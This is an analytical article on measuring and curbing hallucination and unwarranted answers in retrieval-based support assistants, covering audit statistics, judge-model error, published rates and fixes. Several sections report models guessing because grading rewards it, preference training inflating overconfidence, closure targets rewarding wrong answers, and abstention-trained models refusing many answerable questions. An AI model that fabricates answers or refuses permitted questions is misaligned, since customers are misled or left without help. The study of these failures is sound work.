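The overall escalation rate can look right even when the assistant hands over the wrong conversations. *SCOPE* avoids this by judging whether a handoff was warranted separately from whether it happened. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations need a person, and the assistant escalates exactly 100, but only 60 of those are among the 100 that need one. It has missed 40 conversations that needed a person and sent staff 40 that didn't. An operator should count the two errors separately, because a needless handoff costs the shop about $6, while a missed one could leave an injured customer with only instructions for returning a kettle.

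## Measuring how often the failures occur

After one search, the models that Thakur and colleagues tested mishandled an average of 43.6% of unanswerable questions. In a shop that uses an assistant built on such a model, the failure would affect a smaller share of all questions, because the shop's articles cover most of what customers ask. If 10% of questions have no answer in the knowledge base, the failure affects 10% of 43.6%, or about 4.4% of all questions. If the shop wrote more articles and cut the unanswerable share to 2%, the failure would affect less than 1% of questions with no change to the model.

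Other published rates are shares of answers, citations, links or individual claims. Ranking them together would be a mistake, because a system can look excellent or poor depending on which of these the researchers counted.

### One system, two very different rates

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split answers to legal questions into single factual claims and checked each for support. One system, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. On average, 1.5% of the claims in an answer lacked support, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one such claim.

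Both figures describe the same 149 answers, which averaged 17.9 claims each. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.985^17.9).

The choice between a rate per claim and a rate per answer can also reverse a comparison. With the same search, GPT-4 had a lower rate per claim than the open model Mixtral 8x7B (2.9% against 3.4%) but a higher rate per answer (30.9% against 20.1%). Padding also lowers the rate per claim. An assistant that doubled the number of true statements in every reply would roughly halve its rate without removing any errors. For customer support, the share of replies with a failure is usually more useful, because a customer acts on the whole reply.

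Das and colleagues also report stricter rates, which count only claims that the evidence contradicts. These are harder to trust because the strict rate per answer is higher than the ordinary rate in 5 of the 16 combinations of system and legal text, and a strict count should never exceed the ordinary one.

The rates also changed with the questions. On a national civil code, the GPT-5 system had unsupported claims in 8.3% of its answers to the benchmark's questions and 33.8% of its answers to 71 questions that a legal expert wrote separately. According to the paper, its main trends held on the new questions, but an operator who relied on the benchmark rate would have underestimated the rate on the expert's questions by a factor of about four.

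### Auditing a random sample

An operator can avoid most of these problems by measuring their own traffic:

1. Choose a period and list every reply the assistant sent in it, including refusals and handoffs. A list of complaints won't do, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.
2. Use a random number generator to pick 200 replies.
3. Retrieve the stored passages, the model's original draft and the rest of the conversation for each one.
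4. Have two people judge whether the passages were sufficient before they see the reply. They then answer a separate yes-or-no question for each kind of failure.
5. Divide each count by the number of cases in which that failure could have occurred, and report an interval with the rate.

Suppose eight of the 200 replies gave an answer that the passages did not support. That is 4%, but another 200 replies might have contained five or twelve. The Wilson interval, which works better for small percentages than the usual "plus or minus" formula, is

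$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For eight out of 200, it runs from about 2.0% to 7.7%.

Here is how the whole audit might look at the shop, with invented counts:

| Failure | Cases in which it could occur | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
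|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | 200 replies | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1–2.8% |
| At least one unsupported citation | 200 replies | 14 | 7% | 4.2–11.4% |
| Answer given without sufficient passages | 20 questions with insufficient passages | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |
| Over-abstention | 180 questions with sufficient passages | 9 | 5% | 2.7–9.2% |
| Missed handoff | 12 questions that needed a person | 3 | 25% | 9–53% |

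The eight unsupported answers are 4% of all replies and 40% of the replies where the model should have abstained. The shop needs the first figure to estimate what the failures cost and the second to judge how reliably the model abstains when it should. One reply can appear in several rows, so the counts can't be added to get the total number of bad replies.

A sample of 200 replies is enough to roughly estimate the failure rate, but seldom enough to show an improvement. If a later audit finds four unsupported answers instead of eight, its interval is 0.8% to 5.0%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, the shop would need to read about 1,140 replies before the change and another 1,140 after it.

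Reading more of the suspicious replies saves effort, provided the operator weights the results afterwards. Suppose automatic checks flag 500 of 10,000 replies. Reviewers read 100 flagged replies and find 40 bad ones, then read 100 unflagged replies and find two. Simply pooling them gives 42 in 200, or 21%. The correct estimate is

$$\frac{500 \times 0.40 + 9{,}500 \times 0.02}{10{,}000} = 3.9\%$$

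Nearly half of the estimated failures are among the unflagged replies, but the estimate for those replies is based on two cases. The next reviewer should therefore spend their time on unflagged replies.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Replies in one conversation usually aren't, since a misunderstanding in the first reply tends to spoil the rest. Chhabra and colleagues had 469 replies from Dell's support cases, but averaged the scores within each conversation and ran their significance tests on 133 conversations. Treating every reply as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

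### When the judge makes mistakes

A language model can grade far more replies than people can. Chhabra and colleagues estimate that their judge model costs about 1.4 cents per reply, or about $140 for 10,000. But when failures are rare, even a fairly good judge can lead to a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate.

Suppose 4% of replies are bad, and the judge flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 32 of the 40 bad ones and 48 of the 960 good ones. The measured failure rate is 8%, twice the true rate, and most of the flagged replies are good.

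The same judge would report a 5% failure rate even for a perfect assistant. If the shop halved its true rate from 4% to 2%, the reported rate would fall only from 8% to 6.5%, and someone reading the dashboard might think the repair had barely worked.

An operator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If $r$ is the reported rate, $s$ the share of bad replies the judge catches and $f$ the share of good replies it wrongly flags, the true rate is

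$$t = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Here that gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), which is 4%. But $f$ is hard to estimate precisely enough. If people check 100 good replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged five, the interval for $f$ runs from about 2% to 11%. The corrected failure rate is about 7.5% at the low end of that interval and below zero at the high end. The shop would need to check many more good replies for the correction to be useful.

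Estimating $s$ is harder still, because a random sample contains few failures. If people find eight bad replies and the judge caught six, the true share it catches could be anywhere from 41% to 93%. Adding errors to good replies, such as changing a refund amount, produces more failures to test with, though real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Papers often report a judge's rate of agreement with people, which can hide how poorly it detects failures. In the example above, the judge agrees with a perfect human reviewer on 94.4% of replies. A judge that approved everything would agree on 96% but catch no failures. Chhabra and colleagues report 88% agreement on hallucination over 60 replies but don't separate missed failures from false alarms, so readers can't use the figure to correct a measured failure rate.

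The choice of judge can affect comparisons too. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the average scores of both assistants fell. The same assistant stayed ahead, but its lead on short queries, which was not statistically significant with GPT-4 (p = 0.65), became significant with Llama (p = 0.0005). An operator tracking a rate over months should therefore regrade some old replies whenever the judge changes.

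### LinkedIn's rate of under 0.1%

The lowest published hallucination rate for a support assistant comes from LinkedIn. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues replayed past support interactions to compare their full system with three simpler designs. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim they could not attribute to the retrieved articles.

| Design | Replies with an unattributable claim | Replies that fully addressed the inquiry |
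|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Agent that alternates reasoning and searching | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Agent using OpenAI's tool-calling | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full system | Under 0.1% | 87.8% |

The paper attributes the full system's low rate to instructions that make the model build its answer from retrieved articles and not use parametric knowledge when an article is available. Replies also became more complete, so the system didn't achieve the low rate by saying less. About one reply in eight still failed to address the whole inquiry.

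The test used 100 interactions and ran each several times. That is enough to suggest a real improvement, but it can't establish a rate below 0.1% for LinkedIn's traffic. If a system fails at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 100 replies without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 0.1% takes around 3,000 independent replies without a failure.

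Running each of the 100 interactions 30 times would produce 3,000 replies, but they would only show whether the model is consistent on those 100 problems. If 1% of customers ask the kind of question that makes the system invent something, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such question, in which case repeating the set would not reveal the failure.

GPT-4.1 judged the replies and may have missed some failures. On a sample of 100 support chats, its evaluation matched human labels 87% of the time. It flagged almost nothing on the full system, so false alarms can't have been common there. LinkedIn also uses GPT-4.1's scores to decide which prompts to keep in its automatic prompt optimisation, and this can favour prompts whose errors the judge overlooks. Having people read a few hundred of the full system's replies would be a good way to check for missed failures.

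LinkedIn then ran a live test in which it randomly assigned users to the new system or the old one. It planned to run the test for four weeks but stopped after two, once the results were stable. The share of product and technical conversations that ended without involving a human agent rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, across about 89,000 conversations. For customers who wanted to cancel something, the share rose from 61.9% to 66.6%.

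These self-service rates are far more precise than the hallucination figures, but they don't measure correctness, because a customer who accepts a wrong answer and leaves counts as a success. Suppose 10% of a shop's questions have no answer in the documents and its assistant passes them all to staff. If the assistant started guessing instead, self-service could rise by up to ten percentage points, slightly more than LinkedIn's gain. Neither customer satisfaction nor thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback got worse at LinkedIn, so there is no sign that this happened there. Grading a random sample of live replies from both groups would have tested it directly.

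### Planting questions with no answer

A random audit includes few unanswerable questions, only 20 in the invented example. Planting extra ones, like those in DeclineCraft, gives an operator a more precise estimate of how often the assistant answers such questions. If it answers 40 of 100 planted questions, the confidence interval is 31% to 50%, compared with 22% to 61% for eight out of 20. The operator still needs the random audit to measure how common unanswerable questions are in live traffic.

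Do Rosario and colleagues call these questions "knowledge-gap canaries". They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions, found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer, and kept those 18 questions as an unplanned test. Running each question three times gave 54 trials per product.

| Product | Answered | 95% interval | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 9.0–28.7% | 6 |
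| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 13.2–34.9% | 6 |
| Google | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 90.2–99.7% | 33 |

The intervals are calculated as if the 54 trials were independent, but they aren't, because a product tends to handle the same question the same way each time. Counted by question, the two lower rates amount to three and four out of 18, and three out of 18 has an interval of about 6% to 39%. The gap between Google's product and the other two is too large for this extra uncertainty to matter.

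The test counts every answer as a failure, even a correct one, on the grounds that the product must have drawn on parametric knowledge. This rule makes sense for information such as a shop's refund rules, which no model could have learned in training, but most of the answers from Google's product were right. If only wrong answers counted as failures, the rates would be 5.6% for CustomGPT.ai, 11.1% for OpenAI and 37.0% for Google. The paper argues that the same behaviour would produce fabrications on private documents, but acknowledges that it did not test this.

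The authors have a commercial interest in the result, since the product with the lowest rate came from their employer, CustomGPT.ai. They released their logs and hid the products' names from the judges. OpenAI's product came first on the paper's main score, which subtracts four points for each wrong answer. They also disclose that the OpenAI and Google products were explicitly told to decline when the documents lacked an answer. CustomGPT.ai's product was not, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

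A vendor can still benefit from choosing what to measure. A test of caution favors CustomGPT.ai's product, which answered only 86.6% of all the questions correctly, compared with 94.8% for OpenAI's and 96.8% for Google's. The products also ran on different models with little or no reasoning (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash), so the results don't show how each company's strongest model would perform.

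Planted questions also need passages on a closely related subject, or the test will overstate how well the assistant recognises unanswerable questions. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) supplied five irrelevant documents with each question. GPT-5-nano recognised 94% of these questions as unanswerable, and Gemma 4 31B recognised more than 99%. On DeclineCraft, Gemma's figure was 83.3%.

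Planted questions go out of date. Once the returns team writes an article on bundles, the grinder question becomes answerable, and a correct reply would count as a failure. Before every run, the operator should search the whole knowledge base for an answer to each planted question. The operator should also exclude planted questions from any figures on real customers.

### What current models score

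Developers and testing companies publish grounding and hallucination scores for new models, but many of the tests involve no retrieval.

| Test | What the model works from | Does it search? | A recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Its parametric knowledge | No | Gemini 4 Argon: 4% hallucination rate |
| FACTS Grounding | A supplied document | No | GPT-5.2: 76.17% (higher is better) |
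| FACTS Search | Web search results | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 85.56% (higher is better) |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A supplied document to summarise | No | New, harder dataset |
| OpenAI's internal test | Unclear | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% hallucination rate |

The newest scores are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from about the start of November 2026. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The rate has an unusual denominator, which includes only the questions that the model did not get right.

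A model can have a lower hallucination rate than another despite giving more wrong answers. If one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets five wrong and declines five, its hallucination rate is 50%. If another gets 20 right, gets eight wrong and declines 72, its rate is 10%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, on which zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. If that is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 59% of questions correctly and under 5% incorrectly.

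A low rate on this test suggests that a model can detect the limits of its memory. That ability may help when the search returns nothing, but the rate doesn't show whether the model would detect that KB-104 doesn't cover bundles.

FACTS Grounding is closer to the generation step of RAG, because the model has to base its answer on a document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on grounding, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, even though the newer model had the higher average across the four FACTS tests. An operator who upgraded because of the average could have chosen a model that was worse at keeping to the documents. Doroshenko's newsletter reported GPT-5.2 in first place on grounding in March 2026, with 76.17%, though newer models have appeared since.

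Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, replaced the dataset for its leaderboard with a larger and harder one, so a model's hallucination rate on the old dataset can't be compared with another model's rate on the new one.

The hallucination rate OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra shows how uncertain a headline figure can be. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the rate was 4.2% at first, 2% later the same day, and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as the rate itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the model's system card, the technical document published with it, omits even the number of test items, which is needed to calculate a confidence interval.

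### Published rates side by side

The main published rates range from under 0.1% to 98.1%. The Argonne, LinkedIn, T-Tech and Korean rows are the closest match for someone running a support assistant because they come from organisations' own assistants, but even their rates are for different failures.

| System | Date | Share of what | Rate | Chief limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne's assistant (Jiang and colleagues) | 2026 | Live replies | 3.9% or 7.3% with a fault attributed to the model | Two automatic methods disagree, and neither counts answers given in place of an abstention |
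| LinkedIn's support assistant (Wang and colleagues) | August 2026 | Replayed replies | 4.8–6.2% with an unattributable claim in simpler designs, under 0.1% in the full system | Only 100 interactions |
| T-Tech's support assistant (Stoianov and colleagues) | 2026 | Conversation segments | 0.7% with a critical error | Leaves out less serious errors |
| Korean financial assistant (*K-FinHallu*) | 2026 | Replies | 21.9% with a hallucination | Estimated from a partly checked set of flagged replies |
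| Airbnb's drafting assistant (Bako and colleagues) | 2026 | Support cases | 16.7% with quotations insufficient for the approved procedure | 132 cases, and the guidance itself was usually acceptable |
| Keyword search with GPT-5 on the GDPR (Das and colleagues) | August 2026 | Answers, or claims | 20.1% of answers, 1.5% of claims unsupported | 149 benchmark questions |
| Four news assistants (EBU and BBC) | May–June 2025 | Answers | 31% with significant sourcing problems | Includes missing sources, and the products have changed |
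| Ten web search systems (Rao and colleagues) | 2026 | Links | 3.0–13.3% with no trace of ever existing | Counts real pages as invented if they have gone and nobody archived them |
| DeclineCraft's 40 configurations (Thakur and colleagues) | October 2026 | Unanswerable questions | 43.6% mishandled after one search | One game's wiki, and mostly smaller models |
| Three commercial RAG products (Do Rosario and colleagues) | August 2026 | Trials of unanswerable questions | 16.7%, 22.2% and 98.1% answered | 18 questions, from a company that sells one of the products |

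## Why models answer anyway, and what changes it

Do Rosario and colleagues gave three commercial products the same documents and found that they differed widely in how often they answered questions the documents didn't cover. So language models don't inevitably answer such questions. The usual explanations for why they do are the way developers grade models, training on people's preferences, and the operator's instructions and targets.

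### Grading that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model can produce a plausible date because the first stage of training fits it to a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can learn what a birthday looks like without learning whose it is. By the researchers' analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A shop's private refund rules probably don't appear in the text at all.

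Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing decisive.

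Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the rule in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)k$$

by answering. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the grader sets $k = t/(1-t)$, which makes the right-hand side equal to $t$. The penalty is then 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper's text gives 2 points for 0.75, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

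The shop's threshold for escalating follows the same rule. If a handoff costs $6 and a mistake costs $60, a right answer saves $6, while a wrong one costs $54 more than a handoff, or nine times as much as a right answer saves. The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, the same threshold as before.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two assistants. Suppose each gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and is unsure about the other 200. One abstains on all 200, while the other guesses and gets 40 right. The guesser has higher accuracy, 84% to 80%. But if each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, the guesser scores 840 − 480 = 360 and the one that abstained scores 800.

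Do Rosario and colleagues found this kind of reversal among three real products. Google's had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's came first at every penalty they tried, from 1 to 9 points. A penalty doesn't always favor the most cautious product, though. CustomGPT.ai's was the most cautious of the three, but it came last with a 4-point penalty. It had declined 11.1% of the 1,000 questions, although the documents answered all but 18 of them.

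### Objections to the grading argument

The 2025 paper's argument is based on incentives. It doesn't include the direct test, which would be to train the same model under both kinds of grading and count the guesses. In May 2026, *Nature* published a later version of the argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so declining earned no more than a wrong answer. This often weakened the models' own confidence signals. The result fits the grading argument, but it doesn't measure how often models gave unwarranted answers.

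Telling an existing model the scoring rule may also do little. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on factual questions, without retrieval. Some prompts stated a threshold, and some added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average:

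| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more often as the threshold rose. These models responded strongly to the extra line but hardly at all to changes in the threshold. Moon also told them the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04.

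Larger models may do better. By Moon's account, four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 case study abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstains would. Neither result refutes the claim that grading shapes models during development. But an operator who adds a threshold to the prompt and sees more abstentions should try a different value before concluding that the model is comparing its confidence with the threshold.

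For RAG, the penalty rule has another gap. It depends only on whether the answer is right, so a lucky guess about the grinder refund would earn full marks. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, raise the same objection to training on outcomes. A model rewarded for right answers learns which questions it can answer from memory, whatever passages are in the prompt. To avoid this, Do Rosario and colleagues penalise even correct answers when the documents don't contain them.

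### Training on people's preferences

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model on comparisons between pairs of replies to make the preferred kind more likely. If the people or programs choosing between replies favour long, assured ones, the model should learn to produce them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding verbosity and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrication. That is plausible, but how far it applies depends on which replies the preference data rewards.

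Moon tested four open models on multiple-choice questions before and after preference training. Overconfidence, the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus its accuracy, rose in all four, by 9.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy hardly changed.

A simple rescaling of the probabilities removed most of the difference, so the models seem to have kept most of their ability to tell better answers from worse ones. But if an operator set an escalation threshold on a model's raw confidence, the model would still answer too often after such training when it should escalate.

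However, the four models' scores under the stated penalty rule improved over the same stage, so the rise in overconfidence didn't lead to worse decisions on that test. Two of the four were also trained in nearly the same way. Kalai and colleagues point out that preference training has reduced some false statements, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The case that preference training causes padding is weaker. A good test would train two copies of a model on preference data that differs only in the length of the preferred replies, then compare how often each copy pads its answers or gives unsupported ones. Without such a result, it is reasonable to suspect the link but not to treat it as established.

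### Instructions and targets that favour closing the case

Instructions clearly matter, as the effect of the passages-only prompt on DeclineCraft showed.

None of the studies discussed here measured how business targets affect a model's answers, so what follows is inference. Suppose a shop counts every conversation that ends without a handoff to a person as a success. A handoff scores 0 and a reply that satisfies the customer scores 1, so a wrong guess, which would earn nothing on an exam, earns full marks if the customer believes it. The break-even confidence for answering instead of handing off is therefore zero.

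The target would affect the model through the people or software that choose its prompts and training examples. Suppose the shop tries two prompts on 1,000 conversations each. With the first, the assistant closes 800 conversations, including 10 with a wrong answer. With the second, it closes 880, including 40 with a wrong answer. The second prompt does better on the shop's target. But if each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses nine, the first prompt scores 790 − 90 = 700 and the second scores 840 − 360 = 480.

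Records of closed cases can also be unreliable before any model is involved. Jiang and colleagues examined 2,211 support ticket threads at Argonne and found that 18% of those flagged as complete weren't resolved, while 319 resolved threads weren't flagged. These figures don't measure how a model would respond to a closure target, but an operator who used such a flag to select prompts would reward some failures.

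### Changing the prompt

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest fix, and it can work well when the evidence is plainly missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on the same questions with different passages. When none of the passages contained the answer, models told to abstain if the context was insufficient answered at most 1% of the time.

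For the misleading condition, Setiawan took a passage that answered the question and replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one. A passage about the singer Tami Lynn, for example, became a passage about Anne Archer. Four passages without an answer accompanied it. The table gives the average share of questions the models answered:

| Method | With a misleading passage | With good passages |
|---|---|---|
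| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with one from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With the plain instruction to abstain, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name when the passages were misleading. When the passages were good, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers had been right.

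This test is very strict. The altered passage is sufficient context by the definition used so far because it contains an answer, and no other passage gives the true one, so a model confined to the passages has little reason to doubt it. Setiawan also counts every answer as a failure, even when the model correctly overrides the passage from memory. An instruction to abstain addresses missing evidence, so the shop needs another way to find articles that are wrong.

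The last two methods compare the passages with what the model learned in training, and Setiawan offers them only as diagnostics. They would work badly for a shop because they could block correct answers about unusual rules. For example, KB-104 might give a 21-day return window when the model's training strongly favors the more typical 30 days.

A rate of 1% is optimistic even for missing evidence. Chen and colleagues told 12 models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered 40.0 to 99.3% of such questions. Many of these questions came with part of the evidence they needed, like the grinder question, whereas Setiawan had removed all the relevant passages. Setiawan's software also forced every reply to state a decision, "answer" or "abstain", which may have helped.

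A prompt that works on one model can fail on another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an instruction used with GPT-4o, to answer only above a stated confidence threshold, had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. When the researchers tried 20 paraphrases, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100% with 13 of them. Instructions like LinkedIn's, which tells the model to build its answer from retrieved articles, therefore need retesting whenever the model changes.

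### Checking the evidence before the model writes

The next step up in effort is a separate program that decides whether the passages are good enough. Unlike a citation validator, which needs a finished draft, it can run before the model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built one called RINSE, which adds together three scores:

- The first measures whether each part of the question has a match somewhere in the passages. For the grinder question, "bundle" and "return" both do, but in different articles.
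- Another comes from a small model trained to pick out answers. It compares the best candidate answer in any passage with the option that there is none.
- The last comes from the internal state of a model with 1.5 billion parameters after it reads the question and the top five passages together. This is meant to catch answers that depend on several passages.

The researchers tested RINSE by pairing sufficient evidence with similar but insufficient evidence and counting how often it scored the sufficient evidence higher. It did so 83.7% of the time on average across six datasets, where chance is 50%. GPT-6 Luna, using the prompt from Joren and colleagues' sufficiency rater, scored 78.4%, partly because it often gave both pieces of evidence the same yes-or-no verdict. RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

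The benefit is smaller when RINSE determines whether the answering model is called. Across the 12 models, the share of questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the traffic and the costs. If 100 of a shop's 1,000 questions lack sufficient evidence, the check prevents about 12 or 13 unsupported answers and blocks about 70 answers to questions the passages do cover. At the shop's costs, it would save about $675 and add about $421 in handoffs, assuming the unsupported answers would all have been wrong, the others would all have been right, and blocked questions go to staff. The check would lose money if a wrong answer cost less than about $40. The earlier test of Joren and colleagues' method with GPT-5.1 showed the same kind of trade-off, with far larger losses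 on answerable questions.

These figures average over some very weak models, so a team with a stronger model should test it directly. The team should also choose its test questions carefully. Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but only 57.3% of the time when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

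Software can also apply a confidence threshold after the model drafts an answer. Moon had the model rate whether its own answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the ratings into realistic probabilities. Raising the threshold then made the model answer less often, whereas raising a threshold stated in the prompt had not.

The conversion needs examples that resemble live questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than abstaining on every question. With one model, 100 labelled examples were too few to beat always abstaining at that threshold, while 200 gave a small gain. A shop would need to collect and label a few hundred of its own questions, and pay for an extra model query on each reply.

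### Training the model to abstain

Training a model to abstain takes the most work, and it can easily make the model abstain too often. When Thakur and colleagues tested models on DeclineCraft, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on 35.7% of unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version of it fine-tuned to abstain, did so on 89.3%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

If 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer, Trust-Align 3B would mishandle about 11 of them and decline about 508 of the other 900. At the rates given earlier, Gemma 4 31B would mishandle 17 and decline 39. Gemma is about ten times larger, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the training method, but it is relevant to anyone choosing a model to deploy. Thakur and colleagues found the same pattern in two other fine-tuned models, Trust-Align 7B and Abstain-R1 3B. All three became more cautious but gave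 fewer answers, and none clearly beat the best trade-offs available from ordinary models.

Zhang and colleagues investigated why models trained to abstain improve. On factual questions without retrieval, they compared a model trained with a method called TruthRL with one that lacked this training but had a program withhold its less confident answers. TruthRL scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the penalty rule at $t = 0.5$.

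When TruthRL and the program answered the same share of questions, they were almost equally good at choosing which ones to decline. The original model had got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, and about 85% of those the program declined. TruthRL still made fewer errors because its training had also improved its answers.

The researchers therefore suggest training a model only to answer correctly and having a program decide when to abstain. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this one's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The operator can also adjust the program's threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

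Abstention learned in training can also be fragile. Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered about 1% of questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the model answered 93 to 94%. A company that added such a line to reduce padding could undo its abstention training without noticing. A variant trained on four thresholds followed the stated threshold more consistently, but the added line had the same effect on it.

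A company also has to repeat the training for each new model, and has limited control over it when using a closed model through an API. As with the fine-tuning for escalation described earlier, success on the training task doesn't show that the model can judge a new kind of question.

### Testing a change against an unchanged control

At Argonne, the most common fault that Jiang and colleagues traced to the prompt was that the assistant kept asking follow-up questions when the retrieved passages were already sufficient. They rewrote the prompt and replayed 288 questions from real traffic through two models, keeping the retrieved passages fixed. They also reran the old prompt with stored replies turned off, so the models had to write new ones.

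| Replies out of 288 | Old prompt | Old prompt again | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 asked a clarifying question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 didn't ask when it needed to | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 asked a clarifying question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 didn't ask when it needed to | 15 | 17 | 24 |

In these experiments, about a quarter of individual responses changed between runs of the same system. Claude asked 17 fewer clarifying questions when the same prompt was run again. With the new prompt, it asked 44 fewer than in the first run, but a fairer estimate of the new prompt's effect is 27 fewer, because 17 of the 44 also disappeared without a prompt change.

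The error can be much larger when an operator tests a repair only on questions whose replies went wrong. Suppose a fault appears at random in half of all replies to certain questions, and the operator collects 100 replies that have it. If the operator asks those questions again without changing anything, only about 50 of the new replies will have the fault, so a repair that does nothing would appear to have halved the problem. The operator can avoid this by running the old system again on the same questions and comparing the repaired system with that new run.

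The total can also hide changes in individual replies. In one of the Argonne runs, 27 of 188 replies changed, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points. An operator should therefore count how many replies got better and how many got worse, and do the same for the unchanged rerun.

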